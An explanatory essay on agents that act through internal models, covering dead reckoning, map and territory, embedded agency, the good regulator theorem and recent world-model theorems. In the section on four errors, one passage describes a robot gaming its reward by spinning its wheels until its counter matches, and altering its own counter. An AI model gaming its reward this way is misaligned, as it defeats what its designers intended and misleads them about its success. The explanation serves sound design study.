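# Acting through an internal model: how agents reach the world indirectly, and how a task model gets mistaken for the world

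## What it means to act through a model

In artificial intelligence and related parts of philosophy and control theory, an agent is something that acts in an environment. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, who give that definition in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, count people, dogs, worms, lamps, corporations, robots and trading programs as agents. Some agents respond directly to what they sense. Others use an internal model of their surroundings to predict the results of possible actions, and choose an action based on those predictions. An agent that plans with a model plans first for what the model describes, which may differ from its actual surroundings. How much difference an agent can tolerate, and what happens when the agent or its designer forgets about the difference, are questions in the philosophy of science, decision theory and reinforcement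 learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward.

When a driver follows a bus through town, the driver is the agent, and the street with everything on it is the environment. The observation is what the driver can see through the windscreen and in the mirrors. The actions are steering, braking and accelerating. The state is the full condition of the street at a given moment. Part of it is hidden from the driver, such as whether a cyclist who slipped between the bus and the kerb ten seconds ago is still there. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation.

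The usual formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes as a starting point. Write s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action and t for the time step. In the simplest case the environment obeys two rules:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

The next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and the action, and the observation depends on the present state. The agent never receives sₜ. Its policy π selects an action based on the history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ): aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ).

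### Two loops

A reactive agent chooses its actions directly from what it senses, without predicting their consequences. A rule turns each observation into an action, which changes the environment and leads to the next observation. A driver who brakes whenever the brake lights of the bus ahead come on is reactive in that respect, because the rule doesn't represent what braking will do.

A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences in an internal model, and its loop has more steps:

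1. An observation arrives.
2. The agent estimates the present state, combining the observation with its previous estimate and with the action it has just taken.
3. For each of several possible actions, or sequences of actions, it predicts what would follow.
4. It compares the predicted outcomes by its goal and carries out the action that leads to the best of them.
5. The environment responds, and the next observation agrees or disagrees with the prediction.

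The model-based driver estimates that the cyclist is still beside the bus. The driver predicts that overtaking now would bring the car level with the bus just as the cyclist swings out around a parked van. Waiting would delay the car by twenty seconds, and the driver chooses to wait.

An agent's world model is what it uses internally to predict how its surroundings change and respond to its actions. Zhu notes that researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators. A task model is narrower and contains only what someone thought was needed for one problem. The target of either model is the part of the world that its maker or user wants it to represent.

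The line between the two kinds of agent is not always clear. A driver might follow the rule "do not overtake within a minute of losing sight of a cyclist", which requires memory but no prediction. A habit formed over years of practice may also reflect the consequences of actions, even though the driver never computes them. Whether every sufficiently capable agent must contain a model in some such sense is a separate question.

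The classic statement of the model-based loop is the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which divides thought into three processes: translating external events into symbols, inferring other symbols from them, and translating the result back into external events, as when builders put up a bridge to a design. Most of Craik's examples were machines, such as Kelvin's tide predictor. Its pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide. Craik supposed that nervous systems do something similar. An organism that carries "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, react to situations before they arise and draw on what it knows of the past. He offered this as a hypothesis and called the anatomical evidence scanty. He also held that any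 working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

### What a model adds

Every agent reaches the world indirectly, even a reactive agent that acts without a model. Sensors can be noisy or broken, as Poole and Mackworth point out, and even a reliable reading may fit several different states of the world. A driver who brakes only in response to brake lights will hit a braking bus whose lights have failed. An agent also controls only the command it sends to its motors or muscles, which may carry the command out badly. A model-based agent has a further stage, the model, between sensing and acting.

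That stage lets an agent act on what it does not currently sense, as the driver does with the cyclist, and compare actions it has never tried. A reactive agent can improve its rule only by search in the territory, that is, by trying options in the world and living with the results. An agent with a model can also search in the map, comparing options by their predicted results. For Craik, the advantages were cheapness, speed and convenience. Engineers tested a model of the liner Queen Mary in a tank, for example, because this cost less than testing in the Atlantic.

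The remaining difference is that a model can prolong errors. A reactive agent that misreads a sensor acts wrongly only while the misreading lasts, but a model-based agent stores its conclusion and can keep acting on it afterwards. If the cyclist turned into a side street while the bus blocked the view, the driver will keep leaving room for the cyclist until they see something that shows the cyclist has gone. Even a perfect view of the opposite pavement does not help, because it has no bearing on that error.

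### Counting wheel turns

A robot that tracks its position by counting the turns of its wheels shows both how a model is useful and how it can go wrong. Suppose each turn should carry the robot half a metre. After 200 turns, it estimates that it is 100 m down the corridor. If the wheels slip by 2%, it has travelled 98 m, and its estimate is 2 m off. Navigators call this method dead reckoning. Poole and Mackworth, under the heading *Agents Modeling the World*, list slipping wheels, a wheel of slightly the wrong diameter, and acceleration that takes time as the usual causes of error.

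How fast the error grows depends on the kind of error. A constant 2% slip adds 2 cm of error per metre, so the robot is 10 m out after 500 m. Independent random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. If each metre adds a random error of typically 2 cm, the typical total after 100 m is 2 cm × √100, or 20 cm. An error in direction also adds up. A robot that starts one degree off its line is about 1.75 m to the side after 100 m, even if it measures distance perfectly.

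In a dark corridor, a robot with only a camera and its counter can still find the right door by counting. A purely reactive robot that steers by the camera gets the same black image at every point, so its rule always returns the same action (or the same probabilities of actions), and it can stop at the right door only by luck. If the doors are 5 m apart, the counting robot can identify the correct one as long as its error stays under 2.5 m, which at 2% slip means for about 125 m of travel. It could not dock with a charging socket that requires accuracy to the centimetre.

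A landmark changes the situation. Say the robot's count puts it at 100 m with a typical error of 2 m, and it then detects a marker that places it at 98 m with a typical error of half a metre. The standard way to combine prediction and reading is filtering, which applies Bayes' rule to both. If the errors follow bell curves, each figure gets a weight of one over its squared error, here 0.25 for the count and 4 for the marker:

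(0.25 × 100 + 4 × 98) / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 98.1 m

The typical error of the combined estimate is just under half a metre, slightly better than the marker alone. But the marker corrects only the robot's estimate of its position, not its model of motion. The robot still counts each wheel turn as half a metre, so after the marker its estimate drifts again by 2 cm per metre. To stop the drift, it would have to use the discrepancy of 2 m in 100 m as evidence about its wheels.

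### An inaccurate model against an accurate glance

The dark corridor seems to support the bold claim in *The Modelling Agent Model* (2022), a short essay on a personal blog, that an "inaccurate direct Model of the Environment is stronger than an accurate indirect Image". The model is direct in the sense that the agent can query it at any time, although the model itself has no direct access to the world. The essay gives two reasons. First, a model need only be consistent with the sensory image, so it can represent things the image leaves out. Second, the structure built into the modelling system rules out some interpretations of the image, so the model can end up more accurate than the senses alone would permit.

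Both reasons are sound, but everything in the model came from earlier observations or from assumptions that a person or evolution built in. The choice is therefore between memory plus assumptions and a single present reading, and memory plus assumptions is often more useful. It is more useful for the robot because the robot needs to know its distance along the corridor, which the camera does not show, and because an error of 2 m is tolerable when doors are 5 m apart.

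The ranking reverses if either condition is removed. Suppose the robot has a bumper switch that closes when it touches the charging station. The switch supplies only one bit, but that bit is accurate, and a robot that trusted its count over the switch would stop 2 m short and try to plug itself in there. Built-in assumptions can also mislead. A robot whose model allows only straight corridors gets more out of each reading in a straight corridor, but in a curved one it fits every reading to the wrong shape. The claim therefore fails as a general rule, though it correctly describes an important class of cases. Agents also seldom have to choose between prediction and sensing. Poole and Mackworth recommend combining the two, and besides filtering they describe a robot that uses its model to predict where a visual feature should appear and then looks only near that place. This makes seeing much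 easier, but it presumably also makes a badly wrong prediction harder to notice, since the robot no longer looks where the contrary evidence would be.

### A map inside the territory

The best-known warning about models, that the map is not the territory, comes from the Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski. In his 1931 paper *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, he imagined a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw, when Dresden actually lies between Paris and Warsaw. Anyone who travels by this map will go astray, because its structure differs from that of the ground. In his 1933 book he added that a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), on the site Mapping as Process, traces how later popularisers, starting with S. I. Hayakawa in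 1939, left out this second point. It matters in practice to an agent, because every map differs from its territory but only some are good enough to travel by.

Korzybski took another point from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who in 1899 had imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. The map is part of the surface it depicts, so it must contain a map of itself, which must contain another map, and so on without end. Royce meant this to illustrate infinity and granted that nobody could draw such a map. An agent that models the world it lives in is in much the same position as Royce's map-maker, because its model is part of that world.

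*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, is made of the same material, and is smaller than it. Much of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

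Emmy must leave things out because her memory is smaller than the world that contains it. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. The world includes those n bits and many others, say N in total, so it has 2ᴺ possible states. Since N is larger than n, some different states of the world must share one description in her memory. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that Emmy might get around this by knowing the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, if these are brief enough to write down. She would then have the right model but could work out its consequences only very roughly, so she would still have less than the whole world to consult when she decides.

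Bayesian learning starts from a collection of possible worlds and discards those that conflict with the evidence, which assumes that the true world is in the collection. An agent that cannot store even one complete world may face misspecification, meaning that none of the hypotheses it can entertain is true. A model can also be inaccurate because it is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who tries to map the final route of an unfinished road, knowing that the construction team will read the map and build so as to prove it wrong. More detail would not make this map accurate, because the map changes the route it describes.

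### Where the agent ends

The division between an agent and its environment is itself part of a model, since someone has to decide where to draw the line. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto draw it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not the limit of its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto usually place the boundary closer to the agent than an animal's skin or a robot's casing. The forum thread *The definition of self* quotes a passage in which they count a robot's motors as part of the environment. They also allow the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes.

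Where the designer draws the boundary between agent and environment affects what the model can represent. If the wheel-counting robot's action is "send this current to the motor", slip happens in the environment, and the model can account for it. If its action is "advance one metre", the designer has assumed that the wheels don't slip. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the boundary of nearly any agent could plausibly be drawn in many places, and cites a result of Jiang (2019) that the best policy can depend on which boundary the designer picks. The Bellman error, a standard measure of how inconsistent an agent's estimates of future reward are from one step to the next, can also depend on this choice.

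A boundary that suits the designer can also mislead the agent. The usual picture shows a fixed policy on one side and a changing world on the other, which is accurate enough for a robot vacuum cleaner that runs the same program every morning. But a robot that assumes its own side is fixed and faultless will attribute every surprise to the world. If it reaches the marker at 98 m when its counter shows 100 m, it will conclude that the corridor is longer than the plan shows. Designers can make a related mistake by giving too much attention to the decision rule and too little to the sensors and motors through which it works. The picture is also inaccurate for an agent that learns or can alter its own hardware, because its actions then change the policy that the picture holds constant.

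### Four errors under one name

When people accuse an agent, or its designer, of mistaking the model for the world, they mean one of four errors, which can occur separately and have different remedies. Nobody makes the mistake literally. In a 1933 passage that Mapping as Process reprints, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell asked whether even the drunkest driver had ever taken the map for the countryside and tried to get somewhere by "crawling like a fly from A to B on the paper".

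The model may misdescribe its target. For example, the robot assumes that one turn of its wheel moves it 50 cm, when it actually moves 49 cm. Every model misdescribes something, so an error is a practical problem only if it matters for the decision at hand. Better measurement helps reduce such errors.

Planning may steer an agent toward its model's errors. Suppose the robot's floor plan shows ten routes to the charger, nine of them correctly, and the tenth looks shortest because the plan omits a wall. A robot that picked a route at random would run into the wall one time in ten, but a robot that picks the shortest route runs into it every time. This is model exploitation, in which an agent prefers a plan because the model is wrong about it. A more thorough search makes the problem worse, and a model that is accurate on average does little to prevent it.

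An agent's goal may be defined in terms of its model or sensors instead of the world. If a designer rewards the robot when its position estimate matches the charger's position, the robot can earn the reward by spinning its wheels on a patch of oil until its wheel counter reaches the right number. The robot's predictions may all be correct, including that spinning will earn the reward, so more accurate knowledge would only help it find such tricks. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it at will, but drawing that boundary in a diagram does not prevent a physical robot from changing its own counter.

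Finally, someone may mistake the limits of the task for the limits of the world. The robot's task model accurately represents a corridor, some doors and a charger, but it contains no people or fire regulations. The robot parks across an emergency exit, and nothing in its model counts against doing so. Terminology in artificial intelligence makes this mistake easy. Philip Agre and Ian Horswill recount in *Lifeworld Analysis* how "task environment" came to refer in the field to the formal structure of choices and outcomes that a problem-solver searches. A designer who uses the term this way has the same name for the formal problem and the building where the robot will operate.

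## Deciding whether an agent needs a model

An agent needs no model if comparing its options directly in the world is practical. Suppose someone has 100 rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. Using a balance that shows only which of two objects is heavier, they compare each rock with the reference and set it aside if it is heavier. Otherwise, they compare it with the best rock found so far and keep the heavier one. This is search in the territory. To search in the map instead, they weigh every rock on a scale that shows its mass, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on those numbers. They then still have to find the winning rock in the pile.

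The balance takes up to 199 comparisons, 100 with the reference and up to 99 with the best rock so far. The spreadsheet takes 101 readings, one for each rock and one for the reference. If a second reference weight is added, the person with the balance has to start again, while the person with the spreadsheet needs only one more reading. For twenty reference weights, the balance takes up to 3,980 comparisons and the spreadsheet takes 120 readings.

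A reading may take longer than a comparison, though. If it takes four times as long, a single task takes as long as 404 comparisons with the spreadsheet and at most 199 with the balance. Even in the worst case for the balance, the spreadsheet takes less total time only from the third task on. A method in between is to sort the rocks with the balance beforehand. If A outweighs B and B outweighs C, nobody has to weigh A against C, so a standard sorting procedure needs at most 573 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. Each new reference then needs at most seven comparisons, first with the middle rock, then with the middle of the half that remains, and so on. The sorted order is also a kind of map, but it contains less information than the list of masses.

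Someone using the balance has to assume only that it works, while someone using the spreadsheet has to assume that the scale stayed calibrated through all the readings, that it is precise enough (a scale that reads to the nearest 5 g cannot separate rocks of 411 g and 412 g), that nobody mistyped a figure, and that each row still belongs to the right rock. Many feedback controllers share the balance's advantage. A thermostat can hold a room near 20 °C without knowing how much heat escapes through the walls, because it responds to the temperature it measures.

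In return, the person can make the spreadsheet before the reference weight arrives, or before anyone knows what the task will be. The spreadsheet also helps with other tasks, such as finding five rocks that together weigh 2 kg. A computer can easily check the roughly 75 million possible sets of five, far too many for a person to weigh on a balance. But the spreadsheet helps only with tasks that depend on weight. It is no use to someone who later wants the prettiest rock, so building a map also means deciding what to put in it.

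### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can produce any of its options and gets feedback on each, and only its final output counts. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries one candidate solution after another. Weighing rocks from a pile is similar, because weighing one leaves the pile unchanged and a bad candidate wastes only time. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. Every decision on the way affects the result and changes which options remain. Similarly, a driver who tries to overtake a bus cannot take the attempt back.

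This is close to the distinction between map and territory, but the two don't always match. Going through the rocks with a balance is selection, although it happens in the territory, and so is biological evolution. A thermostat is a controller with nothing to search. A chess program is a controller because each move in the game is final, but it chooses each move by searching among many in its model of the game. Demski considers this the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. A guided missile may be different, because it can use a simple model to track its target and then compute its course by formula, without comparing options. So an agent can have a world model without ever searching in it.

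Demski proposes two measures for an agent that runs an internal search. Its quality as a selector is how good its choices are according to its own model, and its quality as a controller is how good its results are in the real environment. An agent with a poor model can do very well as a selector and badly as a controller.

Demski is not satisfied with his distinction. He tries to define it by the quality of feedback, by whether choices affect later choices, and by whether each outcome counts as it occurs, but finds cases that fit none of these definitions well. For example, a gambler choosing among slot machines has the same options after every pull, yet Demski counts this as control because every pull costs money. He ends by suggesting that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. For a designer, the label probably matters less than how much time,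 money or risk it takes to try an option in the world. A model that can test options quickly and safely becomes more useful as these increase.

A more basic objection is that the model is itself part of the world. A spreadsheet is a physical arrangement of charges in a computer, so searching it is also searching a piece of the world, and the two methods differ only in where the information is. This is correct, and Royce made the same point with his map of England drawn on English ground. But changing a figure in a spreadsheet does not move a rock, which is why the person can try 75 million combinations without lifting anything. The figure can also be wrong about the rock. Both differences remain even if everything involved is physical, and can come in degrees. Someone who follows a phone map to a park and then looks around for the ice-cream stand is using both methods.

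### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that robots could do without an internal model. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), his *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of sensing and acting.

Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors without a central model. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places it could detect. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, went round the offices collecting empty drinks cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between the fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had closed. The robot didn't have to record that it had found a can.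 If a person put one into its hand, the arm still drew back. This design avoids the risk of acting on a stored conclusion that is out of date.

The usual reply is that such designs fail at tasks that need foresight. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors to deliver a parcel to the fifth floor, and the lift at the end of one stops running at six. At ten to six the corridors look the same to its sensors, so a robot that responds only to what it senses has no basis for choosing between them. A designer can add a rule for this case, but then the designer has made the prediction and must make another for every new building and errand. That may be acceptable for a machine that only collects cans. It won't work when the designer can't list the tasks in advance, which is also when the spreadsheet did better than the balance.

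Brooks's side of the argument has gained support since 1991. Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model now generalise across a wide range of tasks. But they also cite growing evidence that some of these agents have learned models implicitly. This leaves open whether an agent can be general without a model in any form, a question several theorems address.

### The good regulator theorem

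The oldest of them has a slogan for a title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that produces events S and a regulator that responds with events R. Together the two determine an outcome Z. In one of their illustrations a hunter fires at a passing pheasant: the bird's flight and the gun belong to the system, what happens in the hunter's brain belongs to the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

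H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become less predictable. The best regulators are those with the lowest entropy.

For the proof, suppose that a regulator has reached the minimum entropy, but in some state s it sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂. It could then shift some probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall. This would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, which is impossible at the minimum. So all the responses the regulator uses in state s must lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without loss, leaving a mapping h: S → R that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

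That is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, a regulator can heat or cool it, and the outcome is comfort or discomfort. Heating when it is cold and cooling when it is hot always gives comfort, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Choosing at random gives an entropy of one bit. Cooling when it is cold and heating when it is hot always gives discomfort, so the entropy is again zero. By this measure, the regulator that always causes discomfort is as good as the one that always gives comfort, and both are models. Conant and Ashby were open about choosing this measure and discussed a set of "good" outcomes as an alternative, but the theorem concerns only regularity.

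Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that ignores the system can count as a model of it, because a rule that gives the same response in every state is also a mapping. Conant and Ashby's proof also lets the regulator's response depend directly on the state S, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. They allow that some equally successful regulators are not models, only "unnecessarily complex", which contradicts the "every" of their title. They proved that the best regulator, in their sense, can do without randomness. This does not support their conclusion that the brain must model its environment.

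*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute what it shows. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) drops the assumption that state and response together determine the outcome exactly. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different result, that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation in terms of a model. This preserves part of the original intuition, but it makes the model depend on the observer's description as well as on the agent's machinery.

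### The repaired version

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) looks for conditions under which a regulator must build something worth calling a model. It starts with two smaller changes to the theorem, giving the regulator only some data X about the system and having it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it first computed the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data, and then chose its response from that alone. However, a regulator could behave this way without ever computing the posterior.

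The main repair divides the task into two stages. Data X arrive, and the regulator stores a summary M. Later a further input Y arrives, and the regulator must choose its response from M and Y without looking at X again. Wentworth requires four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Its information arrives in stages, so it must keep some of it until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible.
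4. Y can set enough different tasks. Whenever two sets of data lead to different posteriors, there is at least one Y for which the best strategies differ.

If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the best strategy is the same for both, and a regulator that wastes no storage will store the same thing for both. If they lead to different posteriors, the best strategy differs for some Y, so the regulator must store something different for each. What it stores, M, therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior, though the regulator can encode it in any way.

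In the rock pile, X is the morning's weighing and Y is a reference weight that someone announces in the afternoon. If the announcement can only be 1 kg or 2 kg, the person needs to remember just two rocks and can forget every mass. If it can be any weight, they must remember every distinct mass, because each one is a reference weight at which the right answer changes. The fourth condition matters most here, and it shows how uncertainty about the task makes a model necessary.

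The repaired theorem assumes ideal conditions. No real agent makes the best possible decision every time or stores only the information it needs. The theorem also concerns what the agent knows about the state of a system, whereas a planner needs to know how the state will change when it acts.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment whose state changes and an agent that is competent but not necessarily perfect. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and the agent has at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This last assumption excludes ordinary situations, such as one in which a robot can break beyond repair.

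A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in order, or allows alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

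An experimenter can extract an agent's model by offering it choices between goals that amount to bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the experimenter wants to get this figure from a robot that knows the door. The robot must push the closed door ten times and satisfy one of two conditions, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one condition, and an optimal robot picks the more likely one. With r = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so the robot bets on more than six. With r = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it switches to betting on at most seven. The switch shows that the median number of openings in ten pushes is seven, which puts the probability of opening on each push between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. By repeating this for every combination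 of state, action and next state, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole transition model without looking inside the robot.

A robot with some failure rate may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is short for P(s′ | s, a). For the door, with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Depth can make up for a high failure rate: an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success at depth 1,001 still has to reflect the door's probability to within 0.065. The proof does not need competence at every goal of that depth, only at a small family of bets like these.

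The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the door jams once in a hundred pushes, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a jam. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without having learned anything about the jam. Even if a rare event is dangerous, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's policy accounts for it.

Another experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random experience of different lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals of each depth, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, although the environment was very small.

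Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem counts against the strong reading of Brooks, on which a general agent could manage without the information a model contains. It is compatible with his way of building robots, since that information may be spread through the policy with no central model. The theorem does not apply to Herbert, because nobody could give Herbert a new goal.

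### Agents that look one step ahead

At n = 1 the denominator in the bound is zero, so the bound gives no information. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined agents that pursue only goals for the very next step. They proved that nobody can recover any information about a transition probability from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. For example, a robot that must open a door with its next action, by either pushing or pulling, only needs to know which works more often. It will push if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 20%, and also if the figures are 60% and 50%.

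These theorems give a designer no reason to supply a model when the task can be reduced to getting the next step right, as it can for a thermostat or a driver who brakes at brake lights. Longer goals differ because the agent has to weigh one uncertain sequence of steps against another, and a ranking of single steps is not enough to do that.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and that it can see the full state, which left open whether agents without these properties need a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If an agent acts partly at random, the experimenter looks at which bet it is more likely to choose, though the resulting estimate is less accurate. For the door with δ = 0.1, the new bound at depth 201 is about 0.074,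 against 0.048 for a deterministic agent under the original theorem. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best possible success, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the bets require no skill in navigation. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal demands. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start, and for that it has to know the probability. It may not be able to tell when it has won the bet.

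This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer to observations instead, and all observations are alike, the best policy is the same whatever the probabilities are, so the experimenter can learn nothing about them from the policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The extension therefore shows that an agent with poor sensors needs a good model to bet well on events it cannot see, but not that it needs one for ordinary work.

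Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent has to be competent. The original bets have many alternatives, since a door can open seven times out of ten in many different orders, but simpler bets are enough. Asked to choose between three openings in a row and a single failure to open, the best robot chooses the three openings, which have a 34% chance against 30%. It chooses the single failure over four openings in a row, which have only a 24% chance. These two choices alone show that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72. With goals of this sort, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

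### One transition at a time

All these results assume that the agent is competent across a whole family of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot stay competent at every goal depth if its action depends only on the present state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The restriction to such agents matters, because an agent without memory cannot keep track of which sub-goals it has already met. Still, the result weakens the promise that an experimenter could extract an arbitrarily accurate model by making n large enough, since the agent may not stay competent at that depth.

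Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one by one, using only goals that depend on the transition in question. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) · P(1 − P).

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.032. Greater depth shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, so the bound never falls below 0.026 unless the agent becomes more reliable. The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can confirm that an agent has a transition right only if the tester already knows that probability.

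Their reason for working this way also applies to the designer's question. Success at a long task often depends on a few transitions, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order form. An agent can be badly wrong about the others without harm because it never relies on them, so it may need a model of only some parts of its surroundings.

### Containing a model and planning with it

Extracting a model from an agent does not show that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The paper's title in the conference proceedings was *General agents need world models*. The current title replaces "need" with "contain", which fits the proof better.

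A robot could pass every test above without predicting anything, by looking up its actions in a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. Someone with a perfect model could have computed the table and then thrown the model away. An experimenter could still recover the door's 70% from the robot's bets. Like the driver's habits, the robot's actions would reflect consequences that it never computes. Such a table would be absurdly large for any real environment, which is a reason to suspect that compact agents do something else, but none of the theorems deals with size in this way.

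An agent may also have an excellent model but plan badly with it, so it fails at many goals and the extraction may miss what it knows. An agent's knowledge may also have gaps that these goals never expose. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same step. An agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which variable causes the other, because the transition probabilities are compatible with both answers. But it would need to know this if someone altered the environment so that one variable no longer responded to the other.

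To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, they identify activity that represents the state of the agent's surroundings, such as the position in a board game. They then change that activity and check whether the agent acts as if the position had changed. This shows only that the agent uses a representation of the present state. To test for planning, they need to change the predicted consequence of an action. If an engineer resets the door's probability from 0.7 to zero inside a robot that plans, the robot will immediately choose other routes for every errand that would have led through the door. The robot with the table has no such number, so the engineer would have to correct every affected entry separately. However, a single wrong number in a planner can spoil every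 plan that relies on it.

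## Choosing what the model must get right

An error in a model spoils a plan only if it changes which option comes out best, and the size of the error is a poor guide to whether it will. Suppose a driver at midday can take the river road, which takes 30 minutes, or the ring road, which takes 32. A model fitted to midday traffic predicts 33 minutes for the river road and 31 for the ring road. A model fitted to rush-hour traffic predicts 40 and 45. The midday model is off by 2 minutes on average and the rush-hour model by 11.5, but a driver who relies on the midday model will choose the slower road.

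A model's errors affect the choice of road only through their difference. The midday model adds 3 minutes to the river road and takes 1 off the ring road, which shifts the comparison by 4 minutes, more than the true gap of 2. The rush-hour model adds 10 minutes to the river road and 13 to the ring road. Most of that cancels, and the remaining 3 minutes happen to favour the faster road. Accuracy still limits the loss, because a driver who trusts predictions that are never off by more than ε minutes can lose at most 2ε. That limit is 6 minutes for the midday model, with which the driver actually loses 2, and 26 for the rush-hour model, with which the driver loses nothing, partly by luck.

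The ranking of the models reverses if the question is whether the driver can catch a train that leaves in 35 minutes. The midday model correctly predicts that either road is fast enough, while a driver who believed the rush-hour model would stay at home. A designer therefore has to know what a model will be used for before deciding which errors to remove.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives subjective probabilities and utilities from a person's choices among acts. In principle, the person would consider every possible state of the world and choose one policy for an entire life. Savage thought this ridiculous as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead work with a small world, which he defined as a coarse partition of a "grand world". A single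 small-world state, such as "rain tomorrow", covers a vast number of grand-world states. A small-world consequence, such as "a taxi ride home", is still uncertain in the grand world, because the ride's value depends on which grand-world state occurs.

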